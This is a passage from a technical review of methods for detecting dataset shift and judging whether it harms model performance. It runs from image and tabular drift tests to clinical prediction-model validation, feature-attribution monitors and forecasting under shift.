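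The choice of summary can matter more than the choice of test. In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) kept the KS tests and the Bonferroni correction but replaced the softmax outputs. For each image, they recorded how strongly it activated the connections in one layer of the classifier, then measured the distance from this pattern to the average pattern for each of the ten classes. Across five image collections with added noise, blur or geometric changes, tests on these distances detected 80% of shifts with 1,000 images, compared with 59% for softmax outputs. With 100 MNIST images, half of them heavily blurred, the detection rate was 92% for the distances and 5% for softmax outputs.

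The advantage did not hold in every experiment. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the version based on the last layer did slightly worse than softmax outputs, although an earlier layer did better. There was also no improvement when only the class proportions changed. The averages again depend on the shift strengths the researchers chose.

### Detected shifts that did no harm

Rabanser and colleagues also investigated the difference they had found between MNIST's official training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as a random split. Many of the images that a domain classifier assigned most confidently to the test set were sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and better centred. KS tests on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

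The sixes were chosen after a look at the same data, which makes the p-value too small, but multiplying it by ten to allow for the other digits would not change the conclusion. A more serious problem is that different people wrote the digits in the two sets, and each person wrote many, so the images are not independent. The difference may reflect the handwriting of particular groups of people more than a fault in the split.

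Rabanser and colleagues proposed a way to judge whether a shift matters using only a few labels. A person labels the new images that the domain classifier scores as most typical of the shifted data, and the researcher compares the image classifier's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the original data. They found that a good estimate required labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the total sample. Because the check uses the most unusual images, it may overstate how much the shift matters for the whole dataset.

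By this check, the difference between the two MNIST sets was harmless, and so was a shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. The researchers put photographs taken from 0° to 175° in one dataset and those from 180° to 355° in the other. Their tests detected the difference, and correctly found none when they shuffled the angles, but the classifier recognised the objects about as well from the new side. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, designed a monitor for models of tabular data to avoid alarms about harmless shifts like this one.

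### When only the outcome rule changes

Pullu and colleagues added a setting in which the distribution of the features, P(X), stays fixed. They used 20 artificial data streams from five families. In each stream, the rule that assigns a class to each example changes at three points, so only P(Y|X) shifts. They compared the first half of each stream with the second half.

The features alone cannot reveal such a change, so Pullu and colleagues ran the multi-column tests on the features together with each example's true class. A hospital could do the same only for patients whose outcomes it already knew.

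MMD, a faster approximation to MMD, a KS test on random projections, and the sliced Wasserstein distance all detected the change in every family. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the data onto many random directions and averages the gaps between the sorted values. KS tests on each column, with a Bonferroni correction, detected the change in three families but in none of the streams from the other two, SINE and MIXED.

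A column-by-column test can correctly raise an alarm here only if the share of each class changes. In SINE and MIXED that share probably stayed about the same, so only the link between class and features changed, as in the two-hospital example with diabetes and the blood-pressure drug. In the other families, the KS alarms may only mean that one class became more common. In the Random Tree family, a quirk of the data generator rescaled the class column whenever the rule changed, and even the simplest tests detected this. Pullu and colleagues note that they did not separate the two sources of signal, which they could have done, for example, by shuffling the class column and testing again.

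Every stream in this comparison contained a change, so it measured detections but not false alarms. This matters most for the sliced Wasserstein distance, which used a fixed threshold instead of a p-value. When Pullu and colleagues ran it on image samples with no shift, it raised an alarm 50% to 100% of the time, so its perfect record on the streams is weak evidence that it can distinguish shifted data from unshifted data. The fast version of MMD kept its false alarm rate close to 5% in the same check.

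### A commercial table with 137.5 million rows

The last setting Pullu and colleagues tested was a table that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. They had no real outcomes, because 148 of the table's 158 numeric columns, including those for clicks and shopping carts, contained only zeros, so they invented a label. The original rule labels a collection of products positive if its images have any similarity to a reference product, which makes 22% of rows positive. The new rule uses text similarity instead, which makes 45% positive. The two rules disagree on 57% of rows.

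The tests received 11 columns: three identifiers, the size of the collection, six measures of similarity and the synthetic label. The researchers divided the table into 50 consecutive blocks of about 2.75 million rows, started the drift about 60% of the way through, and compared each block with a fixed reference sample. The drift changed only the labels and was sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring. Under strong drift, 60% of rows moved three-quarters of the way to the new rule, which changed about 26% of all labels in a fully affected block. Under weak drift, 10% of rows moved a quarter of the way, which changed about 1.4%.

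| Test | Alarms, strong drift | Alarms, weak drift | Alarms, no drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each column, Bonferroni | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KS on random projections | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exact MMD on 3,000 rows | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Fast MMD | 80.4% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

The KS tests raised an alarm at every position because of the identifiers, one of which has about 5.9 million distinct values. Pullu and colleagues compared the first 10,000 rows of the reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each block. These were not random samples, and the KS gap between their identifiers was about 0.20 with or without drift. At these sample sizes, a gap of about 0.02 is significant after the correction. Pullu and colleagues suggest removing identifiers or sampling both sides in the same way, but they tried neither.

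The same sampling could explain why exact MMD nearly always raised an alarm. Pullu and colleagues suspect a mismatch in kernel width, but a permutation test will also reject whenever the reference rows differ consistently from the rest of the table. The fast MMD used a threshold set from 29 blocks before the drift started instead of a permutation test, so it already allowed for any consistent difference.

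The fast version turns each row into 200 numbers by taking cosines of random combinations of the columns, then compares the averages of these numbers between the two datasets. This approximates the Gaussian kernel, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of rows instead of its square. It took 2.7 seconds per block, compared with 36 seconds for exact MMD on a sample of 3,000 rows.

The 80.4% detection rate is an average over the four drift patterns, which ranged from 71% for gradual drift to 95% for sudden drift. These figures are imprecise because each pattern had a single run and at most 21 affected blocks. For 15 detections in 21 blocks, the 95% confidence interval is 50% to 86%.

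The experiment also does not show that MMD detected a change in how the columns relate to one another, because strong drift raised the share of positive labels from 22% to about 32%, which a chi-squared test on the label column alone would easily detect.

The false alarms all came from one unusual block. Its collections were 19% larger on average than those in the reference data, and their similarity scores were 11% to 13% lower, so the alarms reflected a real difference that the researchers had not introduced. The block also helped set the threshold, which was 0.003. Without the block, the average value of the statistic before the drift would have been about 0.00006, roughly one-fiftieth of the threshold.

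This makes the failure on weak drift hard to interpret. Pullu and colleagues report a slight negative correlation between the statistic and the weak drift, about −0.09, but a single outlier before the drift would produce roughly the same correlation. Weak drift raised the share of positive labels from 22.0% to 22.5%. With 100,000 reference rows and 2.75 million rows per block, that is about four standard errors, so a test on the label column might have detected it, although natural variation between blocks, which could be almost as large, would make this harder. Pullu and colleagues describe the result as a failure of this configuration, not a fundamental limit.

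### Smaller tables

Summarising the data with a classifier seems to help less on tabular data than on images. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt simulated ten kinds of shift in 21 tables with between 5 and 370 columns. With 1,000 rows, KS tests on the original columns were right 69% of the time, a random-forest domain classifier 66%, and KS tests on a model's predicted probabilities 54%. If a model doesn't use a column that has shifted, its predictions don't change.

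The predictions were more useful when only the class proportions changed. When the researchers removed some of the majority class, tests on the predictions detected the change 23% of the time, compared with 11% for tests on the columns and 0% for the domain classifier. Combining tests on columns and predictions, with thresholds set by experiment, reached 75% accuracy overall.

The absolute detection rates may be too low, because Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt averaged the p-values of five runs before comparing them with the threshold. Four runs with p = 0.001 and one with p = 0.3 would count as a miss. They also left out multivariate kernel tests, citing Rabanser and colleagues' finding that these do no better than separate univariate tests. That finding came from images, and their study doesn't test whether it also holds for tabular data.

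Singh did include MMD in a test on the 14 columns of the census data. Each daily batch had 200 rows, and only age shifted, rising gradually by up to 20 years over ten days. KS tests raised an alarm on 90% of the days, PSI on 84%, a logistic-regression domain classifier on 46%, and MMD on none.

Tests on single columns have an advantage when the change is in one column, but zero is still suspiciously low for MMD. The census data include a sampling weight with values in the hundreds of thousands, and Singh lists no rescaling among the preparation steps. Without rescaling, that column would dominate the distances between rows, and a 20-year change in age would hardly affect them. The result probably reflects the default settings more than a weakness in kernel tests.

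A broader comparison suggests that no single test is best. Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets*, compared 36 methods on simulated data with 2, 10 or 50 features and between 50 and 1,000 rows in total. The datasets differed in their means, spreads, correlations or distribution shapes. The researchers included no new method of their own, which is unusual in this field. For each method, they found the value that its score exceeded in only 5% of simulations where the datasets had the same distribution, then counted how often the score exceeded that value when the distributions differed.

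Baringhaus and Franz's 2010 test, which is based on distances between examples, had the best average performance. Similar tests did best when the means differed, but several of them did relatively poorly when the spreads differed. A domain classifier using nearest neighbours was among the weakest methods, while one using a neural network did much better but was slow.

Stolte and colleagues found that a researcher would need four to six methods for at least one to perform close to the best method in 90% to 95% of the situations they simulated. Running several tests also requires a multiple-testing correction, which somewhat reduces the power to detect any particular difference.

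## What a shift test says about model performance

Detecting a shift is not enough to predict whether a model will get worse, because a model can work well on data that differ from its training data in almost every feature and can fail on data whose features match exactly.

### Matching features and a failing model

Suppose a model predicts death from one yes-or-no feature, whether a blood marker is raised. At the training hospital, 40% of patients with a raised marker die, compared with 10% of the others, and the model predicts exactly these risks. Researchers then apply the model, unchanged, at three other hospitals. Hospital B has a new treatment that prevents most of the deaths linked to the marker. Hospital C codes the marker the other way round, so "yes" means normal. Hospital D has fewer patients with a raised marker but is otherwise the same as the training hospital.

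| | Training hospital | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with "yes" for the marker | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Deaths among them | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Deaths among the others | 10% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Average predicted risk | 25% | 25% | 25% | 16% |
| Actual deaths | 25% | 10% | 25% | 16% |
| c statistic | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Mean squared error of the predicted risk | 0.165 | 0.135 | 0.255 | 0.120 |

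Hospitals B and C show a conditional shift. Tests on features alone cannot detect it, however many patients they compare, because P(X) = Q(X). Testing the model's predictions doesn't help either, because the model calculates them from the features. At hospital B the model predicts 2.5 times too many deaths and cannot rank patients at all, and at hospital C it ranks them backwards. Comparing death rates would reveal the problem at hospital B. At hospital C the death rate looks normal, so a researcher can detect the change only by examining the marker and the deaths together.

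By contrast, the shift at Hospital D is harmless because the relation that the model learned still holds. With 1,000 patients from each hospital, a chi-squared test on the marker gives a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the predicted risks are still correct for both groups and the c statistic barely changes.

A shift can also be harmless because the model ignores the feature that shifted. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) simulated 50,000 examples with three independent features and an outcome that depended only on the first two. They then raised the third feature by one standard deviation in the new data. A KS test on that feature detected the shift, but neither the distribution of the model's predictions nor its performance changed noticeably. The differences that Rabanser and colleagues detected in MNIST and COIL-100 also left accuracy about the same.

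A feature shift can still hurt performance when P(Y|X) stays the same, as in the earlier example of covariate shift, where more of the evaluation data lay near the border between the classes. The model may also have learned the relation between X and Y poorly for a kind of patient who was rare in the training data.

### Whether it matters how alike the datasets are

In *Are Statistical Tests Really Needed to Compare*, Jin, Gönen and Kattan conclude that researchers should judge a model by its discrimination and calibration on external data, whether or not the datasets differ significantly. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, measured by the c statistic, and calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. By contrast, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, argue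 that researchers cannot interpret these figures until they know how related the two datasets are, because they may otherwise mistake a good score on nearly identical patients for evidence that the model will work elsewhere.

They propose three steps and illustrate them with a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein. The model is a logistic regression on seven patient characteristics and a blood test called D-dimer. They fitted it to 1,295 patients in primary care and evaluated it on three other datasets, the last from secondary care.

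The first step measures how related the datasets are, using a domain classifier and a comparison of predicted risks. Debray and colleagues call the classifier a membership model. They fit it as a logistic regression that includes the outcome and the prediction model's predictors, and report its c statistic. They also compare the linear predictor, which is the prediction model's score before it becomes a probability, between the datasets. A score of s corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The mean score shows whether patients in one dataset have a higher or lower predicted risk overall, and the standard deviation shows how varied the patients are.

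In the second step, Debray and colleagues use outcomes to measure performance, calculating the c statistic and two measures of calibration. Calibration-in-the-large is 0 when the predictions match the overall frequency of the outcome, negative when they are too high and positive when they are too low. The calibration slope is 1 when the predictions are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. In the third step, they use the results of the first step to interpret the performance and decide how to update the model.

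The next table gives their results. The mean linear predictor for each dataset comes from applying the published coefficients to that dataset's published percentages.

| | Training data | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
| Patients with thrombosis | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Patients with an abnormal D-dimer test | 69% | 72% | 46% | 52% |
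| c statistic of the membership model | | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Mean of the linear predictor | −1.75 | −1.72 | −2.67 | −2.41 |
| c statistic of the thrombosis model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.52 | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

Dataset 1 closely resembles the training data, and the standard deviations of the linear predictor are almost equal (1.45 and 1.47). Debray and colleagues therefore read the model's c statistic of 0.76 on this dataset as evidence of reproducibility. Datasets 2 and 3 are easier to tell apart from the training data, so the good results there are evidence that the model transports to other patients. Both datasets also have a wider spread of predicted risk, which makes patients easier to rank, so their higher c statistics do not mean that the model is better there.

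The example also shows the limits of measuring relatedness. Based on the first step, Debray and colleagues expected the prediction model to perform similarly on dataset 1, and its c statistic was similar. But its predicted risks were clearly too high, with the actual odds of thrombosis about 40% lower than predicted. In dataset 2, which the membership model distinguished most easily from the training data, calibration was almost perfect overall. In dataset 3, the actual odds were nearly twice as high as predicted. The predictors in dataset 1 match the training data, so they can't explain why 16% of patients had thrombosis instead of 22%. Something the prediction model doesn't include must differ, which is a conditional shift. The membership model barely detected this shift, even though it includes the outcome, because a difference of six percentage points in one yes-or-no variable produces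 a c statistic of only 0.53.

A membership model can fail to detect a much worse problem. At hospital C in the first table, the marker and the outcome each have the same frequency as at the training hospital. A logistic membership model without a product term would therefore have a coefficient of zero for each and a c statistic of 0.5, even though the prediction model ranks patients backwards. Adding the product of each predictor and the outcome would fix this, but it would require estimating more coefficients.

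The remedies in the third step follow from the calibration figures. Debray and colleagues re-estimated only the model's constant for dataset 1, left the model unchanged for dataset 2, and re-estimated both the constant and the overall slope for dataset 3. The first step requires the individual records behind the training data, which outside researchers often don't have, so Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor.

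### What a change in the c statistic can hide

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, evaluated a permutation test as a shortcut that merges the first two steps. The test shuffles patients between the training and evaluation data, refits the model each time, and checks whether the real c statistic on the evaluation data is unusually low. If it isn't, the researcher concludes that the model transports. Nieboer and Steyerberg had also worked on Debray's framework, so they had a stake in the comparison. However, the simulations are simple enough to check by hand.

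Each simulation had one normally distributed predictor, with a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 3 in the training population. In one scenario, the predictor varied more among the evaluation patients (a standard deviation of 1.5) and had a weaker effect (a coefficient of 2). These changes offset each other (1.5 × 2 = 1 × 3), so the c statistic stayed at 0.92. But the model still used a coefficient of about 3, which made its predictions too extreme. If those predictions had been right, the c statistic would have been 0.96 in patients this varied. The permutation test rejected its null hypothesis in only 1% to 3% of simulations.

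In another scenario, the coefficient stayed at 3 but the patients varied less (a standard deviation of 0.75). The c statistic fell to 0.88, almost exactly what a correct model should achieve on such patients. The model was still correct, but the permutation test rejected in 18% of simulations with 40 patients per dataset and 39% with 200.

To separate the two causes, Nieboer and colleagues recommend a benchmark called the model-based c statistic. The researcher repeatedly draws random outcomes from the evaluation patients' predicted risks and calculates the c statistic for these artificial outcomes. This gives the value to expect if the predicted risks are correct. They applied it to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury, which had a c statistic of 0.71 on its training data and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one study, the c statistic was 0.72, below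 the benchmark of 0.77 even though it was slightly higher than on the training data. In another, it fell to 0.68, but the benchmark was 0.69, so a less varied group of patients explains most of the drop.

They judged that incorrect coefficients mattered in eight studies that had passed the permutation test, and concluded that the model was not transportable to them. That conclusion seems too harsh for the five studies where the c statistic exceeded the benchmark. The predictors had stronger effects in those studies than in the model, so the model ranked patients better than its predictions implied and may only need recalibration.

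These results are a reason not to judge a model by its c statistic alone, but Jin, Gönen and Kattan also ask for calibration. In the scenario where the c statistic stayed at 0.92, the calibration slope would be about 2/3, which would reveal the error without any comparison of the datasets. In the scenario where the c statistic fell to 0.88, the slope would be about 1.

Both positions rely on real outcomes to measure performance, and neither depends on a significance test. Debray and colleagues instead measure how large the difference between the datasets is. The positions differ on what to infer from the results. Measuring discrimination and calibration is enough to find out whether a model works at the hospital that supplied the evaluation data. To claim that it will work at other hospitals, a researcher also needs to report how much the evaluation patients differed from those in the training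 data.

### Testing predictions and explanations

When outcomes are not yet available, researchers can at least test something that depends on the model. The simplest option is to test the distribution of its predictions, as in the KS tests on softmax outputs that did best in the image experiments. These tests ignore features that the model doesn't use, but they can also miss changes that cancel out. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the two ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution in both.

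They propose testing feature attributions instead, using the Shapley values described earlier. They calculate these values for held-out training data and for the new data, then train a logistic regression to tell the two sets apart. An AUC near 0.5 means that the model uses its features in the same way on both. In the example with the swapped ranges, the attributions change and the test detects a shift. For anyone interested in performance, this is a false alarm, because the outcome in the new data is still x₁ + x₂ plus noise and the model is exactly as accurate as before.

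Testing a model's Shapley values can detect joint shifts that tests on single features miss. One experiment used 50,000 examples and a model of the product of two features, whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.2. KS tests on the features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while the same tests on the Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* compares an attribution monitor with seven other methods. In one experiment, the correlation between two features rose in steps. The attribution monitor's output tracked this rise with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for comparing the distributions of predictions and 0.18 for a domain classifier trained on the raw features. The classifier probably did poorly because it was a logistic regression without product terms. In another experiment, a growing share of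 the new data came from a social group that was missing from the training data of an income model, and KS tests on the raw features did as well as the attributions (0.99 and 0.98).

All of these figures measure how closely a monitor follows the size of a shift, not whether accuracy fell. Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't predict a loss of performance because it can't detect conditional shift. The method does capture how much a shift matters to a given model. The new group hardly affected decision trees with only one or two levels, while the attributions of more complex models changed more.

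### Tests that use outcomes

When both datasets have outcomes, researchers can test directly whether P(Y|X) differs between them. Maia Polo and colleagues use domain classifiers to estimate how far the joint distributions differ and how far the feature distributions differ, and subtract the second estimate from the first to get the conditional shift. To get a p-value, they fit a model of the outcome to the labelled data from both datasets, then repeatedly replace every evaluation outcome with a random draw from the model and recalculate the shift. The recalculated values show how large the shift gets by chance when P(Y|X) is the same in both datasets. The false alarm rate is only approximately correct because it depends on how well the fitted model describes the outcomes.

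Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, where the outcome was whether a person would pay a debt at least 30 days late in the next three months. The features drifted from the start. From February 2020, when the three months of outcomes began to overlap with the pandemic, a larger part of the total shift came from the outcomes. They suggest that banks' relief measures, such as longer payment periods, were responsible. Lenders watching only the features would have missed this part of the shift.

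Knowing the type of shift also helps choose a remedy. In an experiment that mixed MNIST digits with digits from the USPS collection, the tests detected a change in P(X) but not in P(Y|X). Maia Polo and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the training images that resembled the new ones, which improved predictions. This improvement is better evidence for the remedy than the non-significant test of P(Y|X), which used only about 310 images from each dataset.

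A change in P(Y|X) need not make a model worse, so other tests raise an alarm only when the model's average error, or loss, increases. Their null hypothesis is that it rises by no more than a tolerance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, name a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas from 2022 as an example, and extend the idea to subgroups. Let Z_P(x) be the model's average loss on examples with features x in the training population, and Z_Q(x) the same for the evaluation population. The total change in loss then has two parts:

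E_Q[loss] − E_P[loss] = (E_Q[Z_P] − E_P[Z_P]) + E_Q[Z_Q − Z_P],

where E_P and E_Q are averages over the two populations. The first part is the effect of seeing different kinds of examples, and the second is the effect of a changed outcome rule. In the example of the blood marker, with squared error as the loss, hospital C's increase of 0.090 comes entirely from the second part, and hospital D's decrease of 0.045 entirely from the first.

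An average can hide a large loss in one group of patients. Singh and colleagues therefore test whether either part exceeds a tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. They use half of the data to find the subgroup where the loss seems to have risen most, and test that subgroup on the other half. In simulations with 8,000 examples from each population, the outcome rule changed only for examples with extreme values of one feature. Their test detected this change 56% of the time, compared with 26% for a kernel test of conditional independence and 6% for MMD.

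They also studied a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients, and by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. The method identified one feature, the number of emergency department visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the effect of the feature shift was no longer significant. A KS test on that column might have found the same error, but it would not have shown that the error was lowering the model's accuracy.

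In another study, the accuracy of a model that predicts public health insurance coverage fell by 13.7% when it was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup, using only demographic features, raised its AUC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 after retraining it for everyone. The confidence intervals of the two updated models overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

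Loss-based alarms can also miss a failing model. At hospital B, the model has become useless for ranking patients, but its mean squared error falls from 0.165 to 0.135 because deaths are rarer there, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Predicting a 10% risk for everyone would give an error of 0.090, so comparing the model with this simple baseline reveals the failure.

### Does a larger shift mean a larger error?

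Monitoring systems often rank shifts by size, assuming that larger ones do more harm. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested this assumption in *Severe but Harmless*, using two pretrained forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on road traffic data. They created three shifts in each of three datasets, which had 1,248 sensors in total: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from one set of sensors to sensors in another area. They measured the size of each shift with the KS statistic, the difference in means and the Wasserstein distance, which for a single feature is the average gap between the sorted values of the two samples being compared. They compared these measurements with the change in forecasting error.

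The error fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and shift. The off-peak shifts had the largest Wasserstein distance in each dataset, yet the error fell by 28% to 55%. Among shifts over time, the error rose most on weekends in San Diego, by 29% for Chronos-2 and 8% for TimesFM. That shift had the smallest Wasserstein distance in its dataset, 55 vehicles per 15 minutes compared with 142 for off-peak hours. Across the nine settings, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20).

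Part of the explanation is that the models subtract the mean of the recent readings and divide by their standard deviation before forecasting, then reverse this at the end. If every reading rises by 1,000, the forecast also rises by 1,000 and the error stays the same, even though the Wasserstein distance is 1,000. Bishi and colleagues confirmed this in the released models, apart from small rounding errors. Standardisation explains why a large shift can be harmless, but not why a small one did harm. Calculating the distance on the standardised readings didn't help, since the correlation was then −0.56.

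A second reason is that some periods are easier to forecast than others. When Bishi and colleagues instead measured error relative to a simple historical average, the correlation was 0.02. With only nine settings, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.65 to 0.67, so this result does not show that the size of a shift is unrelated to the harm it does. They also cite a study that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and the loss of forecasting models across separate datasets. Their experiment does show that ranking shifts by distance can go badly wrong, because the shift with the smallest distance in San Diego was the only one there that increased the error.

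### What a small labelled sample adds

Outcomes for a few patients from the place where doctors will use the model can reveal problems that unlabelled records cannot, however many there are. Suppose a researcher follows 40 randomly chosen patients at hospital C. About 20 have "yes" for the marker, and the model predicts eight deaths among them, but only about two will occur. If the model were right, the chance of two or fewer deaths would be 0.4%.

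The average loss on a labelled sample from the new setting estimates the model's error there, whatever kind of shift caused it. The sample can also help in choosing a model. Bishi and colleagues used past weekends with known traffic to find that the historical average beat both pretrained models on weekends in San Diego. Switching from Chronos-2 to the historical average reduced the weekend error from 26.1 to 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes. Adapting Chronos-2 to the new readings without outcomes had slightly increased the error.

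Calibration is a good first check because Collins and colleagues consider it more likely than discrimination to deteriorate on new data, and because a small sample can often reveal a large error in the overall level of predicted risk. In the first thrombosis dataset, calibration-in-the-large was −0.52 with a standard error of 0.11. With the same precision per patient, a sample of about 280 would detect an error of that size 80% of the time. The fall in the c statistic from 0.79 to 0.76 would be much harder to detect, since with 100 patients the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.11 in each direction.

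Very small samples can mislead. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research*, describes a study of leukaemia relapse that used 44 of its 54 patients to develop the model and the other ten to evaluate it. He argues that when the sample is too small, researchers should use cross-validation or bootstrapping instead of independent validation. Those methods reuse the training data, so they cannot reveal a conditional shift at another hospital. But with ten patients, even a reversal like the one at hospital C could easily go unnoticed.
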